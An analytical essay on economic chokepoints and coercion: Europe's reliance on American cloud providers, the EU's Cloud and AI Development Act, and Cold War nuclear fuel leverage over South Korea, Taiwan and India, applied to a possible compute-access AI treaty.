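Farrell and Newman revised their account of American power after the spring of 2025. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), they argue that the United States used chokepoints alone for more than two decades but must now defend itself against other states that control their own. They compare the change to nuclear proliferation and criticise Washington for cutting the staff who could analyse such threats and for damaging the hubs it still controls.

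Farrell explained the connection to AI in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post on his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. Officials had accepted the drawbacks of the chip controls partly because they thought AI might soon improve itself, and that a country that built such AI first would hardly need the leverage it had lost over China. Farrell doubted that premise in 2025, but AI has since advanced much faster than he allowed for. This weakens that part of his case but not his point about rare earths.

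In October 2026, Farrell and Newman extended the argument in a *Foreign Affairs* article with the political scientist Yeling Tan, which Farrell (2026) summarises in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*. They argue that governments now see the world economy as a contest to control as many chokepoints as possible and deny them to rivals. Each government looks at its own leverage, and few ask what happens when all of them do the same. The result is an economic security dilemma, a term that Farrell credits to David Bulman and Matt Ferchen independently. The idea adapts the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that steps one state takes for its own safety can threaten others, whose responses leave everyone less safe.

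In the fragmentation doom loop that Clayton and colleagues model, governments only retreat from other countries' hubs. In Farrell's account, they also acquire hubs to use against each other, and bystanders get hurt. For example, if the MATCH Act stopped ASML from selling older machines to China, China might deny rare earths to ASML, even though the Dutch government opposes the act.

How hard the dilemma is to escape depends on why states want chokepoints. These invented payoffs are for one of two states:

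| This state's choice | Other state refrains | Other state builds chokepoints |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 10 | 4 |
| Build, out of fear alone | 8 | 6 |
| Build, with gains from coercing others | 12 | 6 |

A state that builds only out of fear prefers to refrain if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to refrain too. Inspections or open stockpile figures could provide that confidence. A state that gains by coercing others should build regardless of what the other does, and only a penalty or an enforceable limit would stop it. China's success in 2025 pushed governments towards the bottom row, because it showed that a chokepoint could win concessions as well as ward off threats. Jervis also thought the dilemma was milder when others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A stockpile of dysprosium is plainly defensive, but a licensing system that covers foreign factories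 could serve either purpose.

### Whether mutual vulnerability keeps the peace

In an older and more hopeful view, two states that can badly hurt each other both hold back. Pham and Scholten (2026) apply a version of this view to supply chains in *The Chain of Peace*. They find that the volume of trade between states no longer does much to deter military conflict, but trade in goods that nobody else can supply still does. An invader that seized Taiwan's chip plants, unlike one that seized an oil field, could not run them without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, so conquest is a poor substitute for trade.

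The truce gives this view some support. China suspended its widest controls, and the United States suspended the rule that had provoked them. A new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China still extended its suspension of the gallium ban five days later. Both governments evidently think that another round like October 2025 would do them too much harm.

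But Pham and Scholten study military conflict, and their finding does not rule out economic coercion. States that would never fight over magnets may still withhold them. The comparison with nuclear deterrence also breaks down over time. Neither superpower in the Cold War could end its vulnerability to the other's missiles by spending more, but with enough money and perhaps ten or fifteen years, the United States can end its dependence on Chinese refining, and China its dependence on American chips. Both are trying, and as one side gets closer, the other has a reason to use its leverage before it disappears.

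Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect trade to continue. When they expect to lose it, dependence can push them towards war, as happened with Japan after the 1941 oil embargo. Two-month extensions do little to reassure leaders that trade will continue. The current extensions expire in January 2027, the same month an American law starts to bar the Defense Department from buying magnets made with Chinese rare earths.

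## Europe's response to its dependence on American cloud services

The United States is not known to have cut any European government off from cloud services, but European governments are preparing for that possibility. According to Fishman, states well beyond Europe are also reducing their reliance on American suppliers, even if they have never been targets and even in fields that Washington has not yet used for pressure. He cites cloud services as an example because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together have more than 70 per cent of the world market. Europeans have so far seen a few smaller incidents, most involving Microsoft.

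### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. That May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press story, cited Court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. He had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

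Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the Court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the Court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the second point in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Neither statement made clear who had disconnected Khan. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the decision had been the Court's, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

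The sanctions were the reason Khan's account was closed, whoever closed it, and an American company could not lawfully have kept serving him without a licence. Microsoft's distinction is still real, because the Court's other staff kept their email. They would have lost it if Washington had sanctioned the whole Court. Reuters reported in September 2025 that American officials were considering such sanctions, and that the Court had paid salaries in advance and begun looking for other software suppliers.

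Washington also sanctioned several judges of the International Criminal Court. One of them, Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde that he had lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. He wanted the EU to forbid European companies to obey the sanctions. The EU had tried this in 2018 with American sanctions on Iran but had little success, as did INSTEX, the channel European governments later set up for trade with Iran.

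### Nayara and the Dutch regulators

In July 2025, European sanctions interrupted a Microsoft customer's service. Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in India, and the Russian company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it, according to WorldECR (2025). The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July, and Microsoft then suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi and temporarily moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court hearing. It was discussing continuity of service with the EU, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

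Nayara complained that no American or Indian law had required the suspension, according to a statement quoted by Baxtel. But EU sanctions bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries, so its lawyers had reason to be cautious. The suspension probably did the refinery little harm. Nayara had to cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The case was alarming because a cloud company had acted on one government's sanctions list against a customer in another country, apparently without warning.

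A 2026 case involved information rather than access. In March, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee reminded ten American technology companies that its subpoenas covered their communications with European regulators (*Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech*, 2026). In May, a Dutch magazine reported that Microsoft had given Congress emails, minutes and invitations that named Dutch officials, according to NL Times' *Microsoft accused of leaking Dutch civil servants' names to U.S. government* (2026). The officials worked on the EU's Digital Services Act, which the American government regards as censorship. DutchNews' *US tech firms share Dutch regulator officials' names with senate* (2026) reports that Meta was also involved and that academics were also named, though it places the inquiry in the Senate.

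These were Microsoft's own dealings with its regulators, and the company did not open any customer's mailbox. But the officials had grounds for concern, because in December 2025 the State Department had refused visas to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who championed the act, and to four campaigners. The Dutch government summoned the American ambassador, according to the news item *Netherlands* (2026).

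### How a government reaches a cloud provider

A government has no authority over a data centre abroad, but it can give orders to the company that runs it. An American president can stop a service by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and signing an order against certain people or organisations. Once the Treasury lists them, American companies may not supply them with money, goods or services without a licence. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The president does not need a court's approval, and the ban applies even if the servers are in Dublin. Washington could also restrict services through export licences for the hardware, as it did in November 2026 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

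American investigators who want data use a different law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused in 2013 to hand over a customer's emails because they were stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that an American warrant did not reach them. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order in each case. Intelligence agencies have separate powers over foreigners' data, such as those they used for PRISM, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas.

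In June 2025 French senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

Customers can protect their data more easily than their access to cloud services. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the provider can hand over only unreadable data, although this works less well for data that the provider's software has to process. Encryption doesn't help if the provider closes the account. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft offered Azure Local, which can run disconnected for a time, and contracts that commit it to defending government customers in American courts. But a disconnected system stops receiving security updates, and a court case could last longer than a hospital or tax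 office can wait. He also argued that if Microsoft willingly cut off customers, "we would not have a business for very long". That is a good reason to think Microsoft would resist an order to cut them off, but it could still lose in court.

### Why customers stay

EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not changed since, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 per cent, a figure that Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) also gives and that comes from the market research company Synergy. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* reports a steeper fall in the European share, from 26 to 10 per cent between 2017 and 2020, so the exact level depends on what one counts. European providers' sales still roughly tripled between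 2017 and 2024, because the market grew to about six times its size, by Synergy's estimate, while their share halved.

If the three American companies left, European providers would have to grow from 15 to 85 per cent of the market to absorb their customers. They could hardly do that at today's prices, so the formula Clayton and colleagues use would understate Europe's losses.

Leaving a cloud provider ought to be easier than leaving SWIFT, because a customer that moves alone doesn't lose its connection to anyone. Moving is still difficult because developers build applications on one provider's databases and tools, and have to rewrite much of that work to use another's. Staff hold certificates in the old system. Providers have also charged customers for taking their data out, though the EU's Data Act will ban those charges from January 2027.

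European companies such as Hetzner and OVHcloud sell basic computing cheaply, but they offer a narrower range of services than American providers, so a customer may need several of them to replace one American provider. OVHcloud had revenue of about €1.1 billion in its 2025 financial year, compared with about $129 billion for Amazon's cloud division. When Airbus prepared a contract in late 2025 to move sensitive systems to a European cloud, its head of digital technology put the chance of finding a suitable provider at about 80 per cent. Airbus is one of Europe's largest and most technically capable companies, so smaller customers probably have less chance of arranging such a move.

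The gap is wider for AI. The EU's data centres had a capacity of about 12.4 gigawatts in 2025, nearly 3 gigawatts short of demand. The European Commission (2026) cites an estimate that infrastructure investment will fall about €75 billion short of Europe's needs up to 2030. European providers also buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia. Switching to a European provider protects customers from having an American company close their accounts, but the provider would still need American chips to expand.

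### What has moved

The most widely reported departures from American software are small, and the largest completed ones began before 2025.

| Organisation | Change | Scale | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria's armed forces | LibreOffice in place of Microsoft Office | about 16,000 computers | 2021 |
| Schleswig-Holstein, a German state | Open-source office software and email | about 30,000 staff | 2024 |
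| International Criminal Court | openDesk, a German state-backed office suite | about 1,800 workstations | reported October 2025 |
| French central government | Its own video-call service in place of Teams and Zoom | 200,000 staff at first, all by 2027 | January 2026 |

The first three rows total fewer than 50,000 users, while Microsoft has more than 400 million paid subscriptions to its office software. Khan's loss of email access can explain the Court's decision and perhaps part of France's. It can't explain the earlier moves by Austria's armed forces and Schleswig-Holstein, although both also presented them mainly as steps towards digital sovereignty, meaning control over their own systems and data. Such moves can also fail. Munich spent about ten years moving some 15,000 computers to Linux, but in 2017 its council voted to go back to Windows.

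Office programs and email are also the easiest to replace, as Nayara found. The databases and applications that governments and companies run on American servers are much harder to move, and there is no sign in the market shares that many have moved.

The research company Gartner expected European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure, meaning services designed to keep foreign governments out, to rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026. In a Gartner survey, 61 per cent of technology chiefs in Western Europe said that geopolitics would make them rely more on local providers. Some services sold as sovereign are American, however. Amazon opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026 and plans to spend €7.8 billion on it by 2040. By comparison, the European Commission's own contract for sovereign cloud services, which it put out to tender in October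 2025, was worth up to €180 million over six years, or up to €30 million a year in a market of about €60 billion.

European opinion has changed faster than spending. In a European Council on Foreign Relations poll from November 2025, only 16 per cent of EU citizens regarded the United States as an ally, down from about a fifth a year earlier. Tariffs and the war in Ukraine probably account for more of that fall than software does. At the Commons hearing, the committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, asked how Britain could reduce the risk from American control of cloud services. Milward answered that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally that bought its exports. Byrne reminded him of the threats against Greenland and wondered whether the White House might one day suspend cloud services as it now imposed tariffs. Distrust had therefore spread through allied governments before any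 of them lost a service, but their dependence had hardly changed, largely because European providers could not yet replace American ones.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also set four levels of protection against foreign control for cloud services that public bodies buy. All public bodies would have to buy services that meet at least level 1. Each member state would assess which activities matter to public order, and those activities could use only services at levels 2 to 4.

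The impact assessment, which Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* summarises, estimates how public uses would divide among the levels:

| Level | Share of public uses | Who could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | American providers generally, by assessing themselves |
| 2 | 20% | Non-European companies that can show no foreign interference |
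| 3 | 9% | Providers under European control, or from countries the EU recognises |
| 4 | 1% | European companies only |

The shares are rough because they come from talks with only three public authorities. On these figures, American providers could still compete for up to nine-tenths of public uses. The Commission wants European providers to have 30 per cent of the whole market by 2035, but its own optimistic scenario reaches only 17 per cent. This gap is unsurprising because reserving a tenth of public use for European providers would shift little of the whole market. If public bodies bought a fifth of all cloud services (an invented figure), the reservation would shift 2 per cent of the market.

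The Commission expects moving systems to cost public bodies between €620 million and €4 billion over three years from 2030. A medium-sized town would pay about €1 million a year for five years to move 30 per cent of its systems. The Commission also estimates savings of €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years, but much of that would come from governments buying together, which they could do with American providers too. The Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave an earlier version of *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) a negative opinion before approving a revised one in May.

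The act is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament set out their aims on 11 November 2026 (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026), and the Parliament's lead negotiators published a draft position about two weeks later (heise online, *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz*, 2026). The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

### Security or industrial policy

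American companies see the act as protectionism. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) makes that case on behalf of CCIA, an industry association whose members include Amazon and Google. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that the objectors are mostly from outside the EU. The objectors have some good evidence of protectionism. The Commission set a target for European firms' market share, which has little to do with whether a particular hospital's records are safe, and part of the act's legal basis is the EU's power to support industry. European companies also want the business. The telecoms association Connect Europe (2026) asks for rules on public demand that "create real market opportunities for European providers".

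According to the GLOBSEC US Foundation, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would leave most of the market open. Access would depend on how sensitive the work is, and most commercial services would be unaffected. Some Europeans think the act is too open. Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it would probably preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence as an information security risk to assess case by case.

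The model by Clayton and colleagues helps to separate the two motives. In it, a government would choose the subsidy even without coercion, and only the restriction is a response to coercion. The act's data centre plans and market share target correspond to the subsidy, while levels 3 and 4, which cover about a tenth of public uses, correspond to the restriction. The act would also let the Commission recognise a third country's safeguards, so that companies from that country could reach level 3, and the Commission has discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and Britain. Recognising countries with safe laws and strong cloud companies would be hard to explain as protectionism, whereas recognising none would make CCIA's complaint look much stronger.

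### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has also tried to deter coercion by threatening to retaliate. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when another country restricts, or threatens to restrict, trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision. Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, calls China's campaign against Lithuania a wake-up call. After Lithuania changed its policy towards Taiwan, China restricted Lithuanian goods and warned companies against using Lithuanian parts.

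The Commission first examines a case, normally for up to four months. The member states then have about eight weeks to decide whether it is coercion, by qualified majority (55 per cent of the states, with 65 per cent of the EU's population). Unlike with sanctions, one government therefore can't block a decision. The Commission next tries to negotiate, and if that fails it can impose tariffs, limit services or investment, exclude companies from public contracts or suspend intellectual property rights. The process could take about a year, while a provider can close an account in minutes.

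The instrument is also a poor fit for the sanctions on Khan, which put pressure on the Court, because the Court is neither the EU nor a member state. Greenland was a much better fit. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them in the EU, unless the United States could acquire the island. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for using the instrument, but Trump withdrew the threat within days and the EU never started the procedure. Falling markets and the EU's preparations for its own tariffs may have influenced him. Wolf thinks the instrument needs clearer guidelines, and compensation for the companies and countries that a dispute hurts most, so that governments can agree to use it.

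The EU's strongest countermeasure against Washington would be to restrict American digital services, since the United States sells Europe far more services than it buys. But restricting cloud providers would also cut European customers off from services they depend on. The EU could limit the harm to both sides by starting with a ban on American companies in new public contracts and leaving existing systems alone. A larger European cloud industry would make the threat of broader restrictions believable, even if most customers never switched to it.

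## Nuclear fuel supply and the states that depended on it

Europe's worry about cloud services has a precedent in nuclear power. In the 1970s many countries ran, or planned to run, power stations on American-enriched uranium, and the United States used that dependence to hold them to promises not to build nuclear weapons. This is the closest precedent for a treaty that would give countries access to compute only if they kept its terms.

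Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily, and most power reactors need fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. In the 1960s the United States was almost the only seller of enrichment outside the communist bloc, because it had built three enormous plants for its weapons programme and no longer needed all their output.

In return for fuel and reactors, buyers promised to use them peacefully, admitted inspectors and usually accepted an American veto over reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Plutonium can go into new fuel or into bombs. American officials quoted in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) hoped as early as 1957 that their country's lead would make buyers readier to accept such conditions. In 1974 a government study listed "dependence on external supply" among the ways to influence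 foreign programmes.

### South Korea's reprocessing contract

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified documents, traces the programme largely to Washington's 1970 decision to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country. Seoul then arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. An American official calculated that the plant would produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. South Korean ministers replied that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same.

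Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, applied pressure first by insisting that Seoul join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea joined in April 1975. Canada later refused to complete the sale without an assurance that South Korea would not build the reprocessing plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023).

Washington's main threat was to withhold $249 million in American credits for Kori-2, South Korea's second nuclear power reactor. Habib and Lord (1975) proposed this in *Korean Reprocessing*, a secret memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, but ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts or threatening the military alliance. They suspected that Seoul was partly bluffing, but warned that American leverage was shrinking as other suppliers appeared. French companies were already discussing reactor sales.

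Fuel could not have been a strong threat in 1975, because South Korea had no power reactor in operation until 1978. The credits mattered more, since the country was planning a large nuclear industry and could not easily finance it alone. The State Department had resolved internally to leave the alliance out of the dispute, but in December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korean officials whether the plant was worth risking the political and security partnership as well as nuclear cooperation.

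On 14 January 1976 South Korea's deputy prime minister told Sneider that his government had come a long way towards cancelling its nuclear reprocessing contract but still wanted assurances about what the United States would do in return, according to *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976). Seoul cancelled the contract later that month.

Choi and Lee (2024) argue in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* that South Korea gave up the reprocessing plant because it saw that France would not deliver it. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted American help with missiles and computers and was holding back approval of the plant. France had also told Washington that it would accept a cancellation if someone repaid its company's costs. Lodal and Elliott put these costs at about $4 million in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a White House staff memorandum.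 American pressure on South Korea worked partly because the United States had also made it worthwhile for France to withdraw.

American military protection probably mattered more to Seoul than reactors did. Park told the Washington Post in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella, and Choi and Lee write that President Gerald Ford's assurances about troops and tactical nuclear weapons helped to settle the dispute. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park suspended the weapons programme in December 1976, but related work continued, partly in response to American plans to withdraw an infantry division and nuclear weapons. The United States was still helping to finance and fuel South Korea's reactors, so a weaker promise of protection is the likelier reason the work continued.

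The restriction on reprocessing has lasted about fifty years. According to *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Park, 2025), a 2015 agreement eased it by recognising South Korean research on one reprocessing method and allowing the country to have used fuel reprocessed abroad. The agreement also opened a route to enrichment, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that the approval procedure is so complex that South Korea has never used it. The country has 26 commercial reactors, and its storage pools for used fuel are due to fill up in 2030. In November 2025 Washington agreed to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing.

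### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan also depended on the United States for reactors and defence, but it repeatedly tested U.S. limits on its nuclear activities. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) documents three confrontations in three years and a fourth a decade later.

| Year | What American officials found | What Taiwan did |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A secret effort to obtain reprocessing technology | Promised to stop all reprocessing work |
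| 1977 | Research better suited to weapons than to power; inspectors also found an unguarded exit from a reactor's fuel pond | Suspended the reactor and closed a laboratory able to separate plutonium |
| 1978 | Signs of secret uranium enrichment | Declared that it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons |
| 1988 | A new plutonium laboratory | Dismantled it and shut the reactor for good |

The research reactor came from Canada and was the same model as the one that made the plutonium for India's first nuclear test. In 1973 American visitors had warned Taiwan's foreign minister that nuclear cooperation was at risk. The warning had more force in 1977, when a Taiwanese official was in Washington to discuss the licence for the island's first power reactor. A 1978 law allowed the US president to suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its commitments.

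Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, who became president in 1978, instead attributed this treatment to Taiwan's vulnerability. He told the American ambassador that it let Washington deal with Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". The United States was then preparing to recognise the government in Beijing, and its defence treaty with Taiwan ended at the start of 1980.

American pressure succeeded within weeks in 1988, which suggests that the treaty was not the only thing holding Taiwan back. Taiwan still bought most of its weapons from the United States, but by then reactors running on American-controlled fuel also generated about half of its electricity. Fuel dependence therefore probably mattered more in 1988 than it had in the 1970s, though its effect can't be separated from that of arms sales in this case.

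Taiwan tried to develop nuclear weapons despite its dependence on the United States, but that dependence gave Washington the access to catch each attempt and the means to end it. American teams visited the laboratories regularly, and the deputy director of Taiwan's main nuclear institute, Chang Hsien-yi, was informing for the CIA until the agency brought him out in January 1988. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, the verification arrangements from the 1970s proved essential when the secret work resumed. Without them, the United States might not have known to use its leverage.

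### How buyers found other suppliers

The United States damaged its position as a supplier mainly by being unreliable. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the enrichment plants, began requiring customers to commit years before they needed the fuel. Utilities hurried to sign, and by July 1974 the commission had sold all its capacity. It stopped taking orders and made its commitments to dozens of planned foreign reactors conditional.

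Brazil had bought its first reactor from the American company Westinghouse but could no longer count on fuel for the next ones. Nobody meant this as coercion, but it had a similar effect. In June 1975 Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Brazilian navy later built a secret enrichment plant of its own.

Rival enrichment suppliers were already on the way:

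| Supplier | Decision | First deliveries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Treaty signed in 1970 | Mid-1970s | Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany |
| Soviet Union | Contract with France in 1971 | 1973 | – |
| Eurodif | Company founded in 1973 | 1979 | France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and, from 1975, Iran |

All three decisions came before the United States closed its order book in July 1974, so the closure cannot have caused them. European governments already wanted their own supply, for commercial reasons and for independence, and the closure brought them customers.

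In 1978 Congress changed the terms for the remaining customers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act made exports conditional on inspection of all a buyer's nuclear sites, including those built without American help, and required the government to renegotiate existing agreements. When the European Community was slow to agree to talks, the United States held up fuel shipments to it for several months. The law alarmed the allies but did not get them to accept its terms, and from 1980 presidents waived the renegotiation requirement for the Community every year until the old agreement expired in 1995.

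By the mid-1980s the American share of enrichment sales outside the communist bloc had fallen from nearly all to roughly half. The 1978 law probably explains only part of the fall. Utilities had cancelled many planned reactors, leaving the world with too much enrichment capacity, and the ageing American plants used far more electricity than Urenco's centrifuges. The last of the three American plants closed in 2013. A decade later Russia was enriching about a quarter of the uranium that American reactors used. When Congress banned Russian imports in 2024, it allowed waivers until 2028 because the United States, once the dominant supplier, could not replace them at once.

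The conditions on buyers survived the United States' loss of market share because the new sellers gradually adopted them. India's test in 1974 led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear trade. France and West Germany at first agreed only to restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the group did not require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear sites until 1992, 14 years after the United States did. By 2017, Miller counted 12 countries that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of them belonged to the group, so a buyer could choose among suppliers but could not easily avoid the inspection requirement.

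### India's Tarapur reactors

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, before the suppliers had reached their agreement, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had given it. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The United States kept sending fuel, with delays, to India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. The American company General Electric had built the station, and in 1963 the United States had promised to supply its enriched uranium for 30 years.

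The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 gave India until March 1980 to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, and India refused. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter did not want to alienate India, so he approved two more shipments of fuel for the Tarapur reactors, and the Senate upheld his decision by two votes. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would take over the supply. China and Russia later sold fuel for Tarapur too.

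India never accepted the condition that all its nuclear sites be open to inspection. It allowed inspectors at Tarapur but excluded them from its weapons sites, and it tested five more devices in 1998. Ten years later the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rules.

The American threat put little pressure on India. Tarapur provided only a little more than 1 per cent of the country's generating capacity in 1980, and most of its later reactors were designed to run on natural uranium, partly so that India would not need foreign enrichment. India also had no American troops or defence treaty to lose.

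### Whether the threat of sanctions deters

South Korea, Taiwan and India are only three cases, and scholars have often picked them because they were dramatic. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) tested the wider pattern using statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

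Nicholas Miller found that sanctions since the late 1970s had failed to halt existing weapons programmes, but that the threat of them had deterred other states from starting. The threat became credible then because Congress passed laws cutting off aid to states that acquired reprocessing or enrichment technology outside the rules. States that depended on the United States for trade or security had the most to lose and no longer started programmes. Those that still went ahead, such as North Korea, had little to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed.

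Counting only the sanctions that were imposed understates the effect of American pressure. In a hypothetical case, 20 governments consider building a bomb, and 12 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 11 of the 12. The other nine governments start programmes, and sanctions then stop the one dependent state among them. The sanctions succeeded in only one of nine cases, but American pressure kept 12 of the 20 governments from the bomb.

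In a 2017 study, Miller asked whether nuclear power leads to nuclear weapons. Of the countries that had built, begun or inherited power reactors by 2009, 28 never pursued weapons. Seventeen countries pursued them between 1954 and 2009, and only five of those had started a power programme first. Argentina was the only one of the five with a working power reactor at the time, and scholars disagree about whether it wanted a weapon. Miller concluded that countries with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because buying fuel and reactors abroad exposes a country to detection and sanctions.

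The main weakness of both studies is their small number of cases. With 17 programmes in 55 years, reclassifying two or three countries could alter a result. Miller himself doubts whether Iran belongs among the five, because it had suspended its reactor project when the weapons work began. Governments also choose how dependent to become. One that wants a bomb may avoid foreign reactors, as Israel did, so a peaceful record among reactor buyers may partly reflect who decided to buy. Because Miller's measure of dependence combines trade with security, it cannot show that economic pressure alone would have been enough.

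Scholars reviewing Miller's later book for ISSF, an online forum on international security, mostly found the case for sanctions convincing. One reviewer, however, doubted that a polarised Congress would keep enforcing the policy, citing President Trump's exit from the Iran deal. Pakistan's case also raises doubts. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment plant, but restored it two years later because it needed help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan went on to build the bomb. Miller (2019) argues that sanctions will stay useful only if states that comply get prompt and worthwhile relief, with government export credits to help deliver it. The credits for Kori-2 had worked this way.

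If Miller is right, a threat to cut off compute would work best on dependent states that have not yet started a leading AI programme of their own, something the United States and China both did long ago.

### How far compute resembles reactor fuel

Compute is at least as concentrated today as enrichment was in the 1970s, after the new suppliers entered. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that between 6 and 59 companies make each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Fewer suppliers are easier to bring into one agreement. But enrichment went from one large seller in 1970 to four by 1980, so concentration alone does not show how long a hub will last.

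Chips should be harder to replace than enriched uranium. Uranium from Urenco was identical to uranium from Tennessee, and the fuel that reactors need has changed little in fifty years, so a newcomer only had to meet a fixed standard. Miller cites work showing that a country with fairly modest skills could build centrifuges, and that most countries that did so escaped detection. A newcomer in chips has to catch up with technology that keeps advancing, as China's experience with extreme ultraviolet lithography shows.

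A reactor needs about a third of its fuel replaced every year or two, so a refusal to sell eventually shuts it down. Installed chips need no such deliveries, so a chip supplier has more leverage than a fuel supplier did only when it rents out the compute.

The largest difference may be that South Korea and Taiwan gave way to the United States, which also defended them against a neighbour. Japan, South Korea and several European countries would be in a similar position under an AI treaty, and their dependence on compute would add to their existing security ties to the United States. China has no such ties, so India in 1980 is the better guide to how it would respond, although China has a much larger stake in foreign chips than India had in Tarapur.

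Chips also involve much more money. The world's reactors need enrichment worth very roughly $5 billion to $10 billion a year at recent prices, while Nvidia alone sold about $17 billion of products to China in the year to January 2025. In 1975 the French government was willing to give up a nuclear sale if its company recovered $4 million. With larger sums at stake, a member has more to lose from a cut-off, but rivals also have more to gain by filling the gap, and companies and governments have more reason to break ranks.

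## What an AI treaty member would lose if cut off from compute

If an AI treaty member gets its compute from other states, what it would lose by withdrawing depends on how much they can take away and how long it would need to make or buy its own. Losing most of its compute for six months may hurt a country less than losing a third of it for five years.

### Three ways to withhold compute

Supplier states could refuse to sell new chips to a departing member, cut off its access to rented chips, or disable the chips it has already installed.

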